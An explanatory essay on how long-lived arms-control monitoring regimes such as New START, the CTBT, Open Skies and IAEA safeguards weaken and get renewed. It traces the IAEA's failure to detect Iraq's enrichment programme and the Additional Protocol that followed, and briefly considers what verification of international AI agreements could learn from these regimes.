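# How long-lived treaty monitoring regimes decay, drift and get renewed, and what an AI agreement must plan for

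## What a treaty monitoring regime is and how it can weaken

When states agree to limit a dangerous technology, each risks keeping its promise while a rival breaks one. A monitoring regime is the rules, staff, instruments, data and money that the parties to a treaty use to check that everyone complies. Some regimes are international organisations with their own laboratories. Others are little more than two governments that swap lists and send each other small teams of inspectors. Most have to work for decades, while instruments wear out, budgets shrink, weapons change and governments quarrel. Researchers who want international agreements on artificial intelligence (AI) often use these regimes as models, so the regimes' long-term record matters outside arms control too.

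### Four regimes and where they stand in December 2026

The Vienna-based International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, checks that states do not divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. These checks, called safeguards, continue as of December 2026, but inspectors have lost access they once had in North Korea and Iran.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions, and a worldwide network of sensors detects the shock waves, sounds and radioactive traces a test would leave. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has never taken effect, because 44 listed states must first ratify it (formally approve it under their own law) and nine, including the United States, Russia and China, have not. Even so, the CTBTO (2026), which runs the network, reports that over 90 percent of the 337 planned facilities are working.

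Under the Treaty on Open Skies, in force since 2002, members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) counted 32 remaining parties. They pledged to carry on, and the treaty stays in force among them because it has no end date.

New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that took effect in 2011, capped each side at 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads and gave each the right to inspect the other's bases. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. When the American, Russian and Chinese presidents met that November, they announced no arms-control talks, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

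### The parts of a monitoring regime

To see what each part of a regime is for, suppose a treaty allows states A and B 100 missile launchers each. Both declare exactly 100, with ten at each of ten bases.

A declaration is a party's own statement of what it holds or does. The other parts of a regime depend on declarations, even though a party can lie in them. If B declares ten launchers at a base and A finds eleven, the eleventh is either a violation or a mistake that B has to explain. Without the declaration, A would have learned only that B owns at least eleven launchers.

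Declarations also need counting rules, so that both sides mean the same thing by "launcher". Under New START, whose text is reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), a land-based missile began to count when it first left the factory, a silo when its door was first in place and closed, and a submarine's launcher when the submarine first went into the water. Some rules gave up accuracy for simplicity. For example, each deployed heavy bomber counted as one warhead, whatever it carried.

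Armies move, repair and scrap launchers, so a declaration soon goes out of date unless the parties keep exchanging data. Under New START the two sides kept a common database, notified each other of changes through dedicated offices, and gave every missile and bomber its own number, which inspectors could look up. If data exchange between countries A and B stops, A is left with an old list. Suppose that list shows ten launchers at each of two bases, and a year later A's inspectors count nine at one and eleven at the other. They cannot tell whether B has cheated or just moved a launcher.

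Inspectors check the declaration against what is physically there. Suppose B hides one extra launcher at one of its ten bases, and A may visit three bases a year, picked at random and at short notice. A's chance of visiting the right base is 30 percent in a given year. Over five years it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 percent, if the launcher stays where it is. Those odds may be enough to deter B, even though A can never be certain. Without inspections, A can rely only on B's declaration and whatever it can observe from a distance.

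However, inspections can miss weapons kept at undeclared sites. New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year, ten at bases for missiles, submarines and bombers and eight at other sites such as storage and repair facilities. All were places that the treaty's lists covered or had once covered. If B keeps its extra launcher in a barn it has never declared, these inspections will not find it.

A state's own satellites and other remote sensors, which treaties call national technical means, can cover the barn, at least in principle. The United States and Russia get most of the information they need from these, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, and since the 1980s their treaties have added data exchanges and inspections. New START barred each side from interfering with the other's satellites or hiding weapons from them, with exceptions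 for ordinary shelters and for cover at missile bases. If A loses its satellites, it can still visit B's ten bases, but it knows very little about the rest of the country.

Satellites cannot replace inspectors either, because they cannot show how many warheads sit under a missile's nose cone. *The End of New START*, by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, recounts what happened after inspections under the treaty stopped. The US State Department saw no sign that Russia had broken out of the treaty's limits, but in three annual reports in a row it could not confirm that Russia was keeping to the limit on warheads.

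Analysts then have to interpret this material. Suppose A's analysts count eleven launchers in a satellite picture of a base that should have ten. They check recent notifications and find that B had reported one launcher stopping there on its way to repair. Without the analysts, A would either raise a false alarm or leave the picture unexamined. In the two-state example, each side does this analysis itself, in secret. The CTBT network sends its readings to a common data centre in Vienna, which within hours gives all the signatories the place, time, depth and size of a suspicious event. For a country without satellites or seismologists of its own, that service may be most of what the regime offers.

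Analysis will leave some questions unanswered. For example, A's inspectors may see a launcher that B says is a training model, and A may doubt it. A body that settles disputes lets the two sides discuss the doubt in private and perhaps agree on how to tell models from real launchers in future. New START had a Bilateral Consultative Commission, which was supposed to meet at least twice a year. Either side could also use it to raise a new kind of weapon that it thought was emerging. When such a body stops meeting, small doubts accumulate, and the parties lose the easiest place to update their rules.

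The last part is a body that acts on findings. Suppose A is now sure that B has 110 launchers. Under a treaty between two states, A has no higher authority to turn to, so it must choose between a protest, a countermeasure and leaving the treaty. The IAEA's Board of Governors can go further and report a state to the United Nations Security Council. If nobody is able or willing to act, B will learn that being caught has no consequences, even if the other parts of the regime work perfectly.

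### Decay, drift, lapse and renewal

A monitoring regime decays when it loses the ability to carry out the checks its rules provide for. If A's inspectorate used to make three visits a year and can now afford only one, the chance of finding B's extra launcher within five years drops from 83 percent to 41 percent. An outsider might not notice the decay, because the treaty's text has not changed.

Drift is a growing gap between what inspectors check under the rules and what matters for compliance. For example, B might start putting its missiles on a new kind of vehicle that the treaty doesn't define as a launcher. Inspectors would still correctly count 100 launchers, but the count would become a worse measure of B's missile force every year. More money or better-trained inspectors would not help, because the fault is in the rules.

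A lapse is a period in which agreed checks do not take place, whether or not the treaty is in force. American and Russian inspectors carried out no inspections for more than a year after START I expired in December 2009. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, General Kevin Chilton, who commanded US nuclear forces at the time, warned that without a new treaty the United States would lose any right to inspect Russian forces. Inspections stopped again during the COVID-19 pandemic, although START I's successor, New START, was in force.

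Renewal is any change of law, method, equipment or funding that restores or extends a regime's ability to check compliance. It can be as small as one new instrument. In October 2026 the CTBTO certified a station in Antarctica that detects very low-frequency sound, the last of its type that the United States had to provide for the network. Engineers shipped about eight tons of instruments and supplies south and crossed the Drake Passage in a sailing boat to build it, according to University of Alaska Fairbanks' *UAF installs final U.S. piece in nuclear treaty monitoring system* (2026).

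Several things can start this weakening. The most ordinary is a lack of money, since a budget can lose value without anyone voting to cut it. According to the CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), its member states adopted a budget with zero nominal growth for 2026 and 2027, meaning that the sum stays fixed in money terms. If prices rise by 3 percent a year, such a budget would buy about 6 percent less after two years and about 26 percent less after ten years of the same policy.

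Ageing equipment is a related cause, since replacing it is an expense that is easy to put off. The CTBTO has so far kept its major equipment in use for longer to delay recapitalization, the planned replacement of stations and their components at the end of their working life. It now warns that running worn-out equipment any longer is not viable.

The object of monitoring can also change, as with B's new vehicle, and this is the usual source of drift. Another cause is loss of access, when a party keeps inspectors or aircraft away from places they have a right to see. The last cause is political exit. A party that leaves is often reacting to one of the other causes, or at least cites one. For example, Janes reported that when the United States announced it would leave Open Skies, it complained that Russia refused flights within a 10-kilometre corridor along its border with two Georgian regions.

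### Expiry, suspension and withdrawal

These three words describe different legal events, though news reports tend to use them interchangeably. New START is a convenient example because two of these events have happened to it and its text provides for the third.

Expiry is the end of a treaty on a date the parties fixed in advance. New START had a ten-year term and could be extended by up to five years. The two governments extended it by the full five years in 2021, and it expired in February 2026 without either side having to act.

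Withdrawal is a party's formal exit under the treaty's terms, usually after a notice period. Either side could leave New START if it decided that "extraordinary events" had put its supreme interests in danger. It had to say what those events were, and the treaty would end three months after the other side received the notice. One withdrawal ends a two-party treaty, but when a treaty has many parties the rest can continue, as they did in Open Skies after the United States and Russia each left with six months' notice.

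Suspension is a party's refusal to perform treaty duties while it remains a party. In February 2023, Russia announced that it was suspending New START. It promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits but stopped sending data, receiving inspectors and attending the commission. The treaty's article on duration and exit provides for extension and withdrawal but not suspension. The United States called the step "irresponsible and unlawful" and, as NTI notes, responded by withholding its own data and barring Russian inspectors. The treaty legally remained in force, and the suspension did not delay its expiry.

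A treaty's legal status therefore does not reliably show whether anyone is checking compliance. New START had no inspections in its last years in force. The CTBT's sensors have supplied data for years even though the treaty has never taken effect, but its members cannot demand an on-site inspection until it does.

### Why proposals for AI agreements borrow from these regimes

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Nuclear models appear to dominate the proposals that deal with catastrophic risk and international security, and a recurring idea is an oversight body similar to the IAEA. The analogy is attractive because both technologies have civilian and military uses, both could harm whole societies, and great powers compete for the lead in both.

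Verifying an AI agreement poses much the same problem. Baker, Kulp and colleagues argue in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that states may refuse to limit their own AI development if they cannot trust others to do likewise. Inspectors would have to confirm both that large collections of AI chips are being used as declared and that nobody is running undeclared collections. In the launcher example, these two tasks correspond to counting launchers at the ten bases and searching the country for the barn.

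Hatz also surveys critics of the comparison, who point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, that it is digital and hard to detect, that private actors do much of the research and development, and that it moves fast and unpredictably. Hatz replies that a precedent can be useful without being a close match, because it helps to learn that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. The objection about speed is probably the most serious for monitoring that has to last. The negotiators of New START could list by name every existing type of missile and heavy bomber the treaty covered, and two of the American missiles listed, the Minuteman III and the Trident II, were still in service when the treaty expired almost sixteen years later. No list of AI models or chips has stayed current for anywhere near that long.

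## 1957–1991: IAEA inspectors check declared material and miss Iraq's weapons programme

When the IAEA opened in 1957, it had no safeguards and nothing to apply them to. David Fischer, who directed its external relations for its first two decades, recalled in 1987 that nuclear supplies then crossed borders under American or European checks, or none. In 1959 the agency's safeguards division had five professionals, two secretaries and no inspectors, according to the IAEA Bulletin (1987).

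### From single reactors to whole countries

In 1961 the Board of Governors approved the first safeguards rules, which covered only small reactors. Inspectors first applied them in 1962 at a research reactor in Norway. The Board extended the rules to reactors of every size in 1965 (IAEA, *IAEA Safeguards*, 1983). By 1968 it had added plants that make fresh fuel and reprocessing plants, which dissolve spent fuel to separate out the plutonium.

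Each agreement under these rules covered a particular plant or shipment, and the seller had often insisted on it. A country could therefore run one reactor that inspectors visited and another that they had no right to see. In 1982 India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa were all running both kinds of facility.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970, ended this arrangement for its members. All except the recognised nuclear powers had to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The Board wrote a standard text for the new agreements, *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), known as INFCIRC/153. Agreements based on this text, called comprehensive safeguards agreements, last as long as the state stays in the NPT.

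By the IAEA's own count, more than 98 percent of the nuclear facilities outside the nuclear powers were under safeguards by the end of 1982. The agency could count only the facilities it knew about, and even comprehensive safeguards agreements relied on states to declare their own plants.

### What inspectors had to detect

INFCIRC/153 set inspectors the technical objective of "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material". The agency then had to decide what quantity counted as significant and how quickly it needed to detect a diversion.

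A significant quantity is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. The IAEA set it at 8 kg for plutonium. For uranium, it depends on enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope used in uranium bombs. In highly enriched uranium, where that share is at least 20 percent, the significant quantity is 25 kg of uranium-235. In less enriched uranium it is 75 kg, because the state would still have to enrich it further.

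These thresholds may be too high. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment reported in *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) that many analysts thought so, and that the US Department of Energy had declared 4 kg of plutonium enough for a weapon.

The agency aimed to detect a diversion within roughly the time a state would need to turn the material into bomb parts. Its advisers estimated this at seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium already in metal form, one to three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and about a year for natural or low-enriched uranium. The agency also aimed for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detecting the loss of a significant quantity, with less than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm.

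### How material accountancy works

The main method was material accountancy, which resembles a shop's annual stocktaking. The operator divides a plant into material balance areas, drawn so that everything entering or leaving each one can be measured. Suppose one area starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships out 480 kg. Its book inventory, the amount the records show, is then 120 kg. At the end of the year the operator stops the plant, cleans out the equipment and measures what is there. If this physical inventory comes to 117 kg, the other 3 kg is "material unaccounted for".

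The state reports these figures to the IAEA. Inspectors compare them with the plant's records and measure a random sample of the material themselves. They then have to judge whether the 3 kg is a measurement error, plutonium stuck in the pipes, or plutonium that someone has taken.

At most reactors this is fairly easy, because the fuel comes in large solid assemblies that inspectors can count. Between visits, seals and cameras maintain "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the fuel is. In the early 1980s, automatic cameras photographed the ponds where reactors keep spent fuel, and inspectors reviewed the film every two or three months.

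Plants that handle powders and liquids are much harder to check, because every measurement is slightly wrong and the errors grow with the size of the plant. If a plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it with an error of 1 percent (one standard deviation), the error is 80 kg. Even if nobody takes any plutonium, the measured amount will often be tens of kilograms above or below the amount in the plant's records.

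Inspectors therefore need an alarm level that measurement error alone will rarely reach. To keep false alarms to 5 percent, they must set it 1.645 standard deviations above zero, at about 132 kg. But if someone removes exactly 132 kg, measurement error will push the result below the alarm level half the time. For a 95 percent chance of detection, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard deviations larger, which brings it to 3.29 × 80 kg, or about 263 kg. By the IAEA's definition, that is enough for some 33 bombs. The loss of a single significant quantity would set off the alarm about 6 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when nothing is missing.

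The physicist Marvin Miller made this calculation in 1990 for a reprocessing plant at Rokkasho in Japan and got 246 kg (Lyman 2005, *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran and Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*).

More frequent inventories would help, since less plutonium would pass through the plant between them. But with the same 1 percent error, the plant in the example would need a full inventory about every 11 days to detect a loss of 8 kg. The IAEA thought that four shutdowns a year for inventories was the practical maximum, and that most operators would resist more than one or two.

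In 1983 no plutonium plant this large was under safeguards. The agency could still meet its goal of one significant quantity at all but one of the smaller plants handling plutonium or highly enriched uranium, "although sometimes with difficulty". Lyman describes a later example, a Japanese plant that began making plutonium fuel in 1988, where the operator soon found powder sticking to the insides of the equipment. By 1994 the unaccounted-for plutonium had reached about 69 kg, more than eight significant quantities. The IAEA wanted the operator to cut the equipment open and measure what was inside. The operator resisted until a campaign group made the discrepancy public, then spent $100 million on cleaning and replacing equipment. In November 1996 it announced that the unaccounted-for amount was below 10 kg.

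### Where the inspectors went

Because safeguards followed material, inspectors spent most of their time where there was most of it. INFCIRC/153 built this into its limits on routine inspection, which allowed 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor. For a plant handling plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5 percent, the limit was 30 inspector-days multiplied by the square root of the plant's stock or yearly throughput, whichever was larger. These amounts were measured in "effective kilograms", a unit that counts plutonium at its full weight and most uranium at much less. The 8,000 kg plant could therefore receive up to about 2,700 inspector-days a year, the work of nine full-time inspectors. A site with no more than five effective kilograms could receive one routine inspection a year.

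The agency inspected far less than it had agreed with states because it was short of money. It carried out only 39 percent of the planned inspection effort in 1979 and about 54 percent in 1981. It prioritised the most sensitive plants and cut back inspections at the others.

As a result, much of the inspection work took place in countries that few people suspected. The Office of Technology Assessment named Japan, Germany and Canada, and called this an inefficiency. The IAEA could not easily correct it, because its founding statute forbids discrimination between members. In the early 1980s it normally gave every facility of the same type the same number of inspector-days, whichever country the facility was in. In 1988 it was still using the amount of material under safeguards as one indicator of its workload.

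Checking declared material made sense as long as the most likely way to get a bomb was to divert material from a large civilian industry. According to a 1990 account by the IAEA, most safeguards concepts dated from the early 1970s, when only the nuclear powers had enrichment technology and took care not to pass it on. By 1983 the agency believed that ten or more countries had acquired it. The regime had drifted, because a state that could enrich its own uranium did not need to divert declared material. Inspectors could account for all of that material and still miss a bomb programme.

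### What Iraq declared and what it hid

Iraq joined the NPT in 1969, and its main nuclear site was the Tuwaitha research centre near Baghdad. Israel bombed the centre in June 1981, and many people asked whether safeguards could have caught an Iraqi weapons effort. The IAEA answered in the 1983 booklet that Iraq had been "abiding by its safeguards obligations" and that the inspections planned for the main reactor would have been more than adequate.

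Inspectors kept visiting Tuwaitha twice a year to check declared fuel. Leslie Thorne, a safeguards official who led one of the 1991 inspections, writes in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (1992) that they saw two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a store. These areas took up little more than a quarter of the site. Other buildings there housed undeclared research on two ways of enriching uranium, as *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* recounts.

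In April 1991, after the Gulf War ended in Iraq's defeat, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything it could use to make nuclear weapons and told the IAEA to inspect. Iraq first replied that it had nothing to declare. Nine days later it listed the material already under safeguards, 23 buildings at Tuwaitha and a uranium plant. It left out its enrichment plants and the sites where it was developing a weapon, according to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

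The first team arrived in May and soon found most of the declared fuel. Iraqi staff helped with the measurements and showed the inspectors where they had buried some of it in farmland during the bombing. At the suspect buildings in Tuwaitha the team found no proof, because someone had removed the equipment and scattered debris to cover the traces. But at Tarmiya, which Iraq called a transformer factory, the inspectors noticed that the electricity supply was far too large for one.

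Shortly after the team left, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large discs near Tuwaitha. These turned out to be magnets for calutrons, machines that separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest of the uranium by bending a beam of ions in a magnetic field. The United States had used calutrons in the Second World War, then abandoned them for a different method. Governments had given the first team intelligence that pointed to centrifuges instead.

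Thorne describes the second inspection as a chase. Iraqi officials kept the team out of a military camp for three days, and by the time they let it in, the equipment was gone. The team then turned up unannounced at another camp. While guards argued with the team at the gate, two inspectors climbed a water tower and saw a convoy leaving by the back. Two others drove after it and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with calutron parts.

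On 7 July Iraq admitted to a large enrichment programme. Iraq also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported before, some of it from Brazil, Niger and Portugal. The IAEA had regarded comparing exporters' and importers' reports as a useful way to spot such material, but it had not worked here. On 18 July the Board found Iraq in breach of its safeguards agreement. In September a team seized documents in Baghdad that described work on bomb design, and Iraqi officials held the inspectors in a car park for days to try to get the papers back.

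Iraq had also cheated inside the declared facilities. The IAEA's *Iraq's Non-Compliance with Its Safeguards Obligations* (1991) records that Iraq secretly made several kilograms of uranium fuel, irradiated it in a reactor that inspectors visited, and separated plutonium from it. Inspectors who counted the declared fuel would have found nothing missing. The six grams of plutonium, less than a thousandth of a significant quantity, were too little to be a threat, but Iraq had practised producing plutonium for a bomb under safeguards without anyone noticing.

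### Whether the law kept inspectors out

Inspectors may have missed the programme because the law kept them away from undeclared places, or because the IAEA had a right to inspect them and did not use it. INFCIRC/153 partly supports both explanations.

The safeguards agreement limited routine inspections to the "strategic points" that the IAEA and the state had agreed on for each declared plant. It exempted mining and ore processing. The IAEA thought its right to inspect a plant without nuclear material was "somewhat unclear", which would have made it harder to demand a visit to the second calutron plant Iraq planned at Ash Sharqat. In its 1983 booklet, the agency said that inspectors had no right to search a country for unreported facilities and that no state would accept such a search.

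But the same model agreement gave the IAEA the "right and obligation" to apply safeguards to all the material in a state's peaceful activities, whether or not the state had declared it. It also provided for special inspections, which let the agency ask to see other places if it considered the information from the state and from routine visits inadequate. The agency had to consult the state first and get its agreement. If the state refused, the Board could call on it to act without delay. If the agency still could not verify that nothing was missing, the Board could report the matter to the Security Council.

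So the law did not forbid the IAEA to ask about the rest of Tuwaitha, but the agency made no such request before the war. When it described the limits on its inspectors' powers in 1983, it did not mention special inspections as a way round them. Some member states first suggested making more use of them at the NPT's 1990 review conference. The reluctance is understandable, because a special inspection singles out one state as a suspect, and the IAEA held that an international secretariat could not speculate about its members' intentions.

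Disuse seems the better explanation for Tuwaitha, because inspectors were already on the site twice a year and could see without satellite images that most of it was closed to them. Disuse explains Tarmiya less well. The agency had press rumours about secret work in Iraq but no hard information, so it had no particular reason to ask about a transformer factory. In 1983 it had assumed that national intelligence services would probably detect any significant secret plant, and that the state which found it could tell the Board. But those services did not recognise the calutron programme until inspectors brought back photographs from Tarmiya in 1991.

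A special inspection also might not have found much. The IAEA had to consult Iraq first, which would have given it a warning, and Iraq needed only three days to empty a military camp of calutron parts. If Iraq had refused the inspection, the question would at least have gone to the Board. The IAEA gained wider access and better information only after 1991. The teams that exposed the programme that year relied on a Security Council mandate and reconnaissance photographs, not the safeguards agreement. Iraq still turned them away at the gate, even though it had been defeated and was under sanctions.

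## 1991–2026: The IAEA gains wider access and new methods

In February 1992, seven months after finding Iraq in breach, the Board of Governors confirmed that the IAEA had to check whether a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. A declaration is correct if the listed material is where the state says it is, and complete if the state has left nothing out. Inspectors had mostly checked correctness, for practical rather than legal reasons, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1995). This explanation fits what happened at Tuwaitha, but the agency also had a motive for giving it, because it wanted to adopt new methods without asking every member for new powers.

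North Korea and South Africa added to the pressure. The agency had trouble verifying North Korea's declaration. South Africa, which had just joined the NPT, cooperated with a series of inspections in 1993 and gave the agency a good example of how to check a declaration for completeness. That April, an advisory group of safeguards experts recommended improvements. The Board asked for concrete proposals in June, and in December the agency's staff presented Programme 93+2, named after its starting year and the two years they had allowed for it, although it took about three and a half.

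### New methods under the old law

Whether the agency needed new law depended on how it read INFCIRC/153, the model safeguards agreement. Under a broad reading, the agency's duty to look for undeclared material gave it whatever powers the job required, while a strict reading limited it to the powers stated in the text. The IAEA's lawyers took a position between the two and went through the proposals one by one.

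INFCIRC/153 clearly permitted environmental sampling, the search for traces of nuclear material on surfaces or in soil and water. It allows inspectors to use any objective method of proven technical feasibility, and the agency "shall take full account of technological developments in the field of safeguards". These clauses can cover techniques that the drafters did not foresee. To prove that sampling worked, the agency arranged twelve field trials in eleven countries, at reactors, research centres, and enrichment and reprocessing plants. Samples from in or near a building often showed what people were doing inside, and sometimes what they had done there before.

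The Board had already asked states in 1992 to submit design information earlier. Until then, a state normally had to describe a new plant no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The Board now wanted the description as soon as the government decided to build, which gave inspectors years to plan their checks and watch the construction.

The agency also decided that it could analyse any outside information it had, including news reports, scientific papers and material from other governments, because its agreements required it to draw conclusions. Its staff began to build a model of every known route to a bomb, listing the equipment, materials, training and traces that would reveal each step. They estimated that the work would take three specialists and about $300,000 a year.

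In June 1995, the staff divided the programme into measures that existing law allowed and those that needed new law. *Strengthened Safeguards System Progress Report* (1998) explains that nobody knew then how soon states would approve the whole package. The Board took note of the plan for the measures already allowed and urged states to cooperate, so the agency could start using them while governments argued over the rest.

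### How a swipe sample reveals undeclared enrichment

A state might declare that a plant enriches uranium to no more than 5 percent, for reactor fuel, but secretly enrich some to 60 percent there.

Enrichment plants process uranium as a gas, uranium hexafluoride. A little escapes when workers connect or disconnect equipment. This gas reacts with moisture in the air to form solid particles, often around a thousandth of a millimetre across, which settle on floors, pipes and ledges. Each particle keeps the enrichment level of the gas it came from, and cleaning is unlikely to remove every particle.

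An inspector puts on fresh gloves, wipes several surfaces with clean cotton cloths and seals them in bags. The IAEA's laboratory at Seibersdorf, near Vienna, screens the samples and sends some to specialised laboratories in member states, which do not learn where the samples came from. These laboratories use mass spectrometers, instruments that separate atoms by weight, to measure how much of the uranium is uranium-235.

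They can do this in two ways. The first, bulk analysis, dissolves the whole sample and gives an average. If a cloth holds 1,000 particles of equal size, 990 of natural uranium (0.7 percent uranium-235) and 10 of the secret 60 percent material, the average is about 1.3 percent, which is well under the declared limit, so nobody would suspect anything.

Particle analysis measures particles one at a time, and a single result of 60 percent would contradict the declaration. Finding such a particle is difficult. In 1995 the IAEA based its cost estimate on 20 particles per sample, at about $10,000 a sample. If a laboratory picks 20 particles at random from the cloth in the example, the chance of getting at least one of the ten is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18 percent. With five such cloths the chance is about 63 percent. Newer instruments are more likely to find one because they first scan the sample for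 particles that look unusually enriched.

The agency then asks the state for an explanation. The state may reply that second-hand equipment carried the particles in from abroad, and inspectors will need more samples and the supplier's records to test that claim. A particle also doesn't show how much enriched uranium the state made, and laboratories are still improving their methods for dating particles.

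By the summer of 1996, inspectors had taken their first baseline samples at enrichment plants and at hot cells, shielded rooms for handling highly radioactive material. The agency expected about 100 inspectors to have completed the training by that September, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996). It had forecast 500 to 1,000 samples a year and estimated that 1,000 would cost about $5.2 million. A much later IAEA fact sheet gives 481 environmental samples for one year, slightly below that range.

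### What the Additional Protocol added

Inspectors could take swipe samples only where they were allowed to go, which on routine inspections still meant the agreed "strategic points" in declared plants. Sampling alone would not have got them into the closed buildings at Tuwaitha. The agency concluded that it needed new legal authority to enter any building on a nuclear site routinely, to visit related places that held no nuclear material, and to require reports on much nuclear research and equipment.

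The IAEA first tried these measures in volunteer countries. In four countries, inspectors carried out 27 inspections with broad access, 25 of them without notice. Canada's safeguards authority spent two person-months on the longer declaration the agency wanted, and Finland's spent three person-weeks. These figures helped counter the complaint that the reform would burden states, although they came from countries with well-run nuclear authorities and nothing to hide.

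Governments still argued for a year and a half. Some worried about revealing commercial secrets, others about constitutional limits on what they could let inspectors search. In July 1996, representatives of 61 states began going through a draft article by article, and the Board approved the result, the Model Additional Protocol, in May 1997.

A state that brings the protocol into force must tell the IAEA about its uranium mines, its fuel research, every building on its nuclear sites, and its manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can then ask to see any place on a nuclear site with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already there. They can also ask to take samples elsewhere in the country. If the state cannot let them in, it must try to satisfy them at a neighbouring location or in some other way. The state may cover commercially sensitive equipment during a visit.

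In Iraq, these powers would have helped most at Tuwaitha, which inspectors already visited and where two hours' notice would have left little time to clear a building. At Tarmiya, the agency would still have needed a reason to request access. The protocol and the new use of outside information therefore depend on each other.

### Who has stayed out

Each state decides whether to accept the protocol. Japan's Permanent Mission in Vienna (2026) told the Board in June 2026 that 140 states had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol in force. The five recognised nuclear powers and India also have protocols, but these cover far less of their nuclear activity.

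Some important states remain outside the protocol. Iran signed it in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in 2021, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Saudi Arabia has not signed. Brazil, which enriches uranium, opposes making the protocol compulsory, and Argentina and Egypt have also stayed out for decades. According to Hiroshima for Peace, the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, argues that states which have given up nuclear weapons already carry their share of obligations, and that nobody should turn a voluntary measure into a legal duty.

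Japan and the European Union reply that a comprehensive agreement with a protocol is now the standard for verification. Without a protocol, the agency cannot give credible assurance that a state has no hidden nuclear activities. Their argument is stronger on technical grounds, because a comprehensive agreement alone still has the gap that Iraq used. But the Non-Aligned states are right about the law, because the NPT requires a safeguards agreement and does not mention a protocol.

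A planned nuclear deal between the United States and Saudi Arabia could weaken the standard. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA chief praises US-Saudi nuclear deal despite inspection gaps* reports that inspections could take place at as little as two hours' notice, but only at declared sites. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, reports that the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, nevertheless called the inspection terms "very satisfactory". Fast access would make declared sites harder to misuse, but it would not help inspectors find or enter an undeclared plant.

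### The small quantities protocol

A different document, the small quantities protocol, weakened safeguards. The IAEA introduced it in the 1970s to spare itself and countries with little or no nuclear material pointless paperwork. A state could hold up to ten tonnes of natural uranium under the protocol, which is enough to contain about 71 kg of uranium-235, slightly less than one significant quantity.

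The original text suspended most of the safeguards agreement, including the state's duty to send a first report on its material and the agency's right to inspect. The IAEA therefore had to take the state's word that it qualified, which was hard to defend after Iraq. In September 2005, the Board adopted a revised text that restored the report and the inspections and closed the arrangement to any state that had a nuclear facility or was planning one.

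The Board could not rewrite protocols already in force, so the agency had to exchange letters with each government. By June 2025, 86 states had the revised text and 13 still had the original (IAEA, *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards*, 2025). Saudi Arabia had given up its original protocol only within the previous year.

Most of the remaining states probably have nothing to hide and few officials to deal with the letter. The agency eventually put pressure on them by no longer drawing any safeguards conclusion for states with the original text. This affected 15 countries in its findings for 2024. In the year to June 2025, six states amended or gave up the old protocol.

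### From inspecting plants to assessing whole countries

With more information about each country, the agency could also stop some of its old inspections. For example, inspectors visited spent fuel ponds frequently in case a country quickly diverted the fuel to a reprocessing plant. If the agency is confident that a country has no hidden reprocessing plant, stolen spent fuel is much less of an immediate danger, and inspectors can visit less often.

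This is the idea behind integrated safeguards, a combination of ordinary inspections and Additional Protocol measures that the agency adjusts for each state. To qualify, a state needs the "broader conclusion", a finding that all its nuclear material, not just the declared part, is in peaceful use. The *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) reports that 75 states have this finding, while the agency is still evaluating another 63 that have a protocol. Of the 75 states that had the broader conclusion for 2024, 71 were under integrated safeguards, according to JAEA, Japan's atomic energy research agency.

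The agency then wanted to plan inspections this way for every country, an approach it called the state-level concept. Analysts start with the routes by which a state could get material for a bomb. A country with power reactors but no reprocessing plant, for example, could divert spent fuel, build a hidden plant and separate the plutonium. If the analysts estimate that this would take three years, they class the route as medium term, which covers two to five years. A country with a working enrichment plant might have a route that takes less than two years, and the agency would inspect that plant more often.

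Between 2012 and 2014, Russia led the objections to this plan. It argued that inspectors had always applied the same technical criteria to every country but would now pass judgement on countries, perhaps using intelligence from rival governments. Several other states, including Brazil and Argentina, shared some of these concerns. Russia also complained that the staff had gone ahead without the Board's approval.

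The IAEA (2014) replied that the concept gave neither side any new rights or obligations and did not reinterpret the old ones. It already had such plans for 53 states and would keep using them. It promised to apply the same internal procedures to every country and to consult each government, especially about inspections on its territory.

This reply answered the legal objection better than the one about subjectivity. An analyst has to use judgement to estimate how fast a country could build a secret plant, even if the agency's rights stay the same. But the old uniform method had concentrated inspections in countries that few people suspected.

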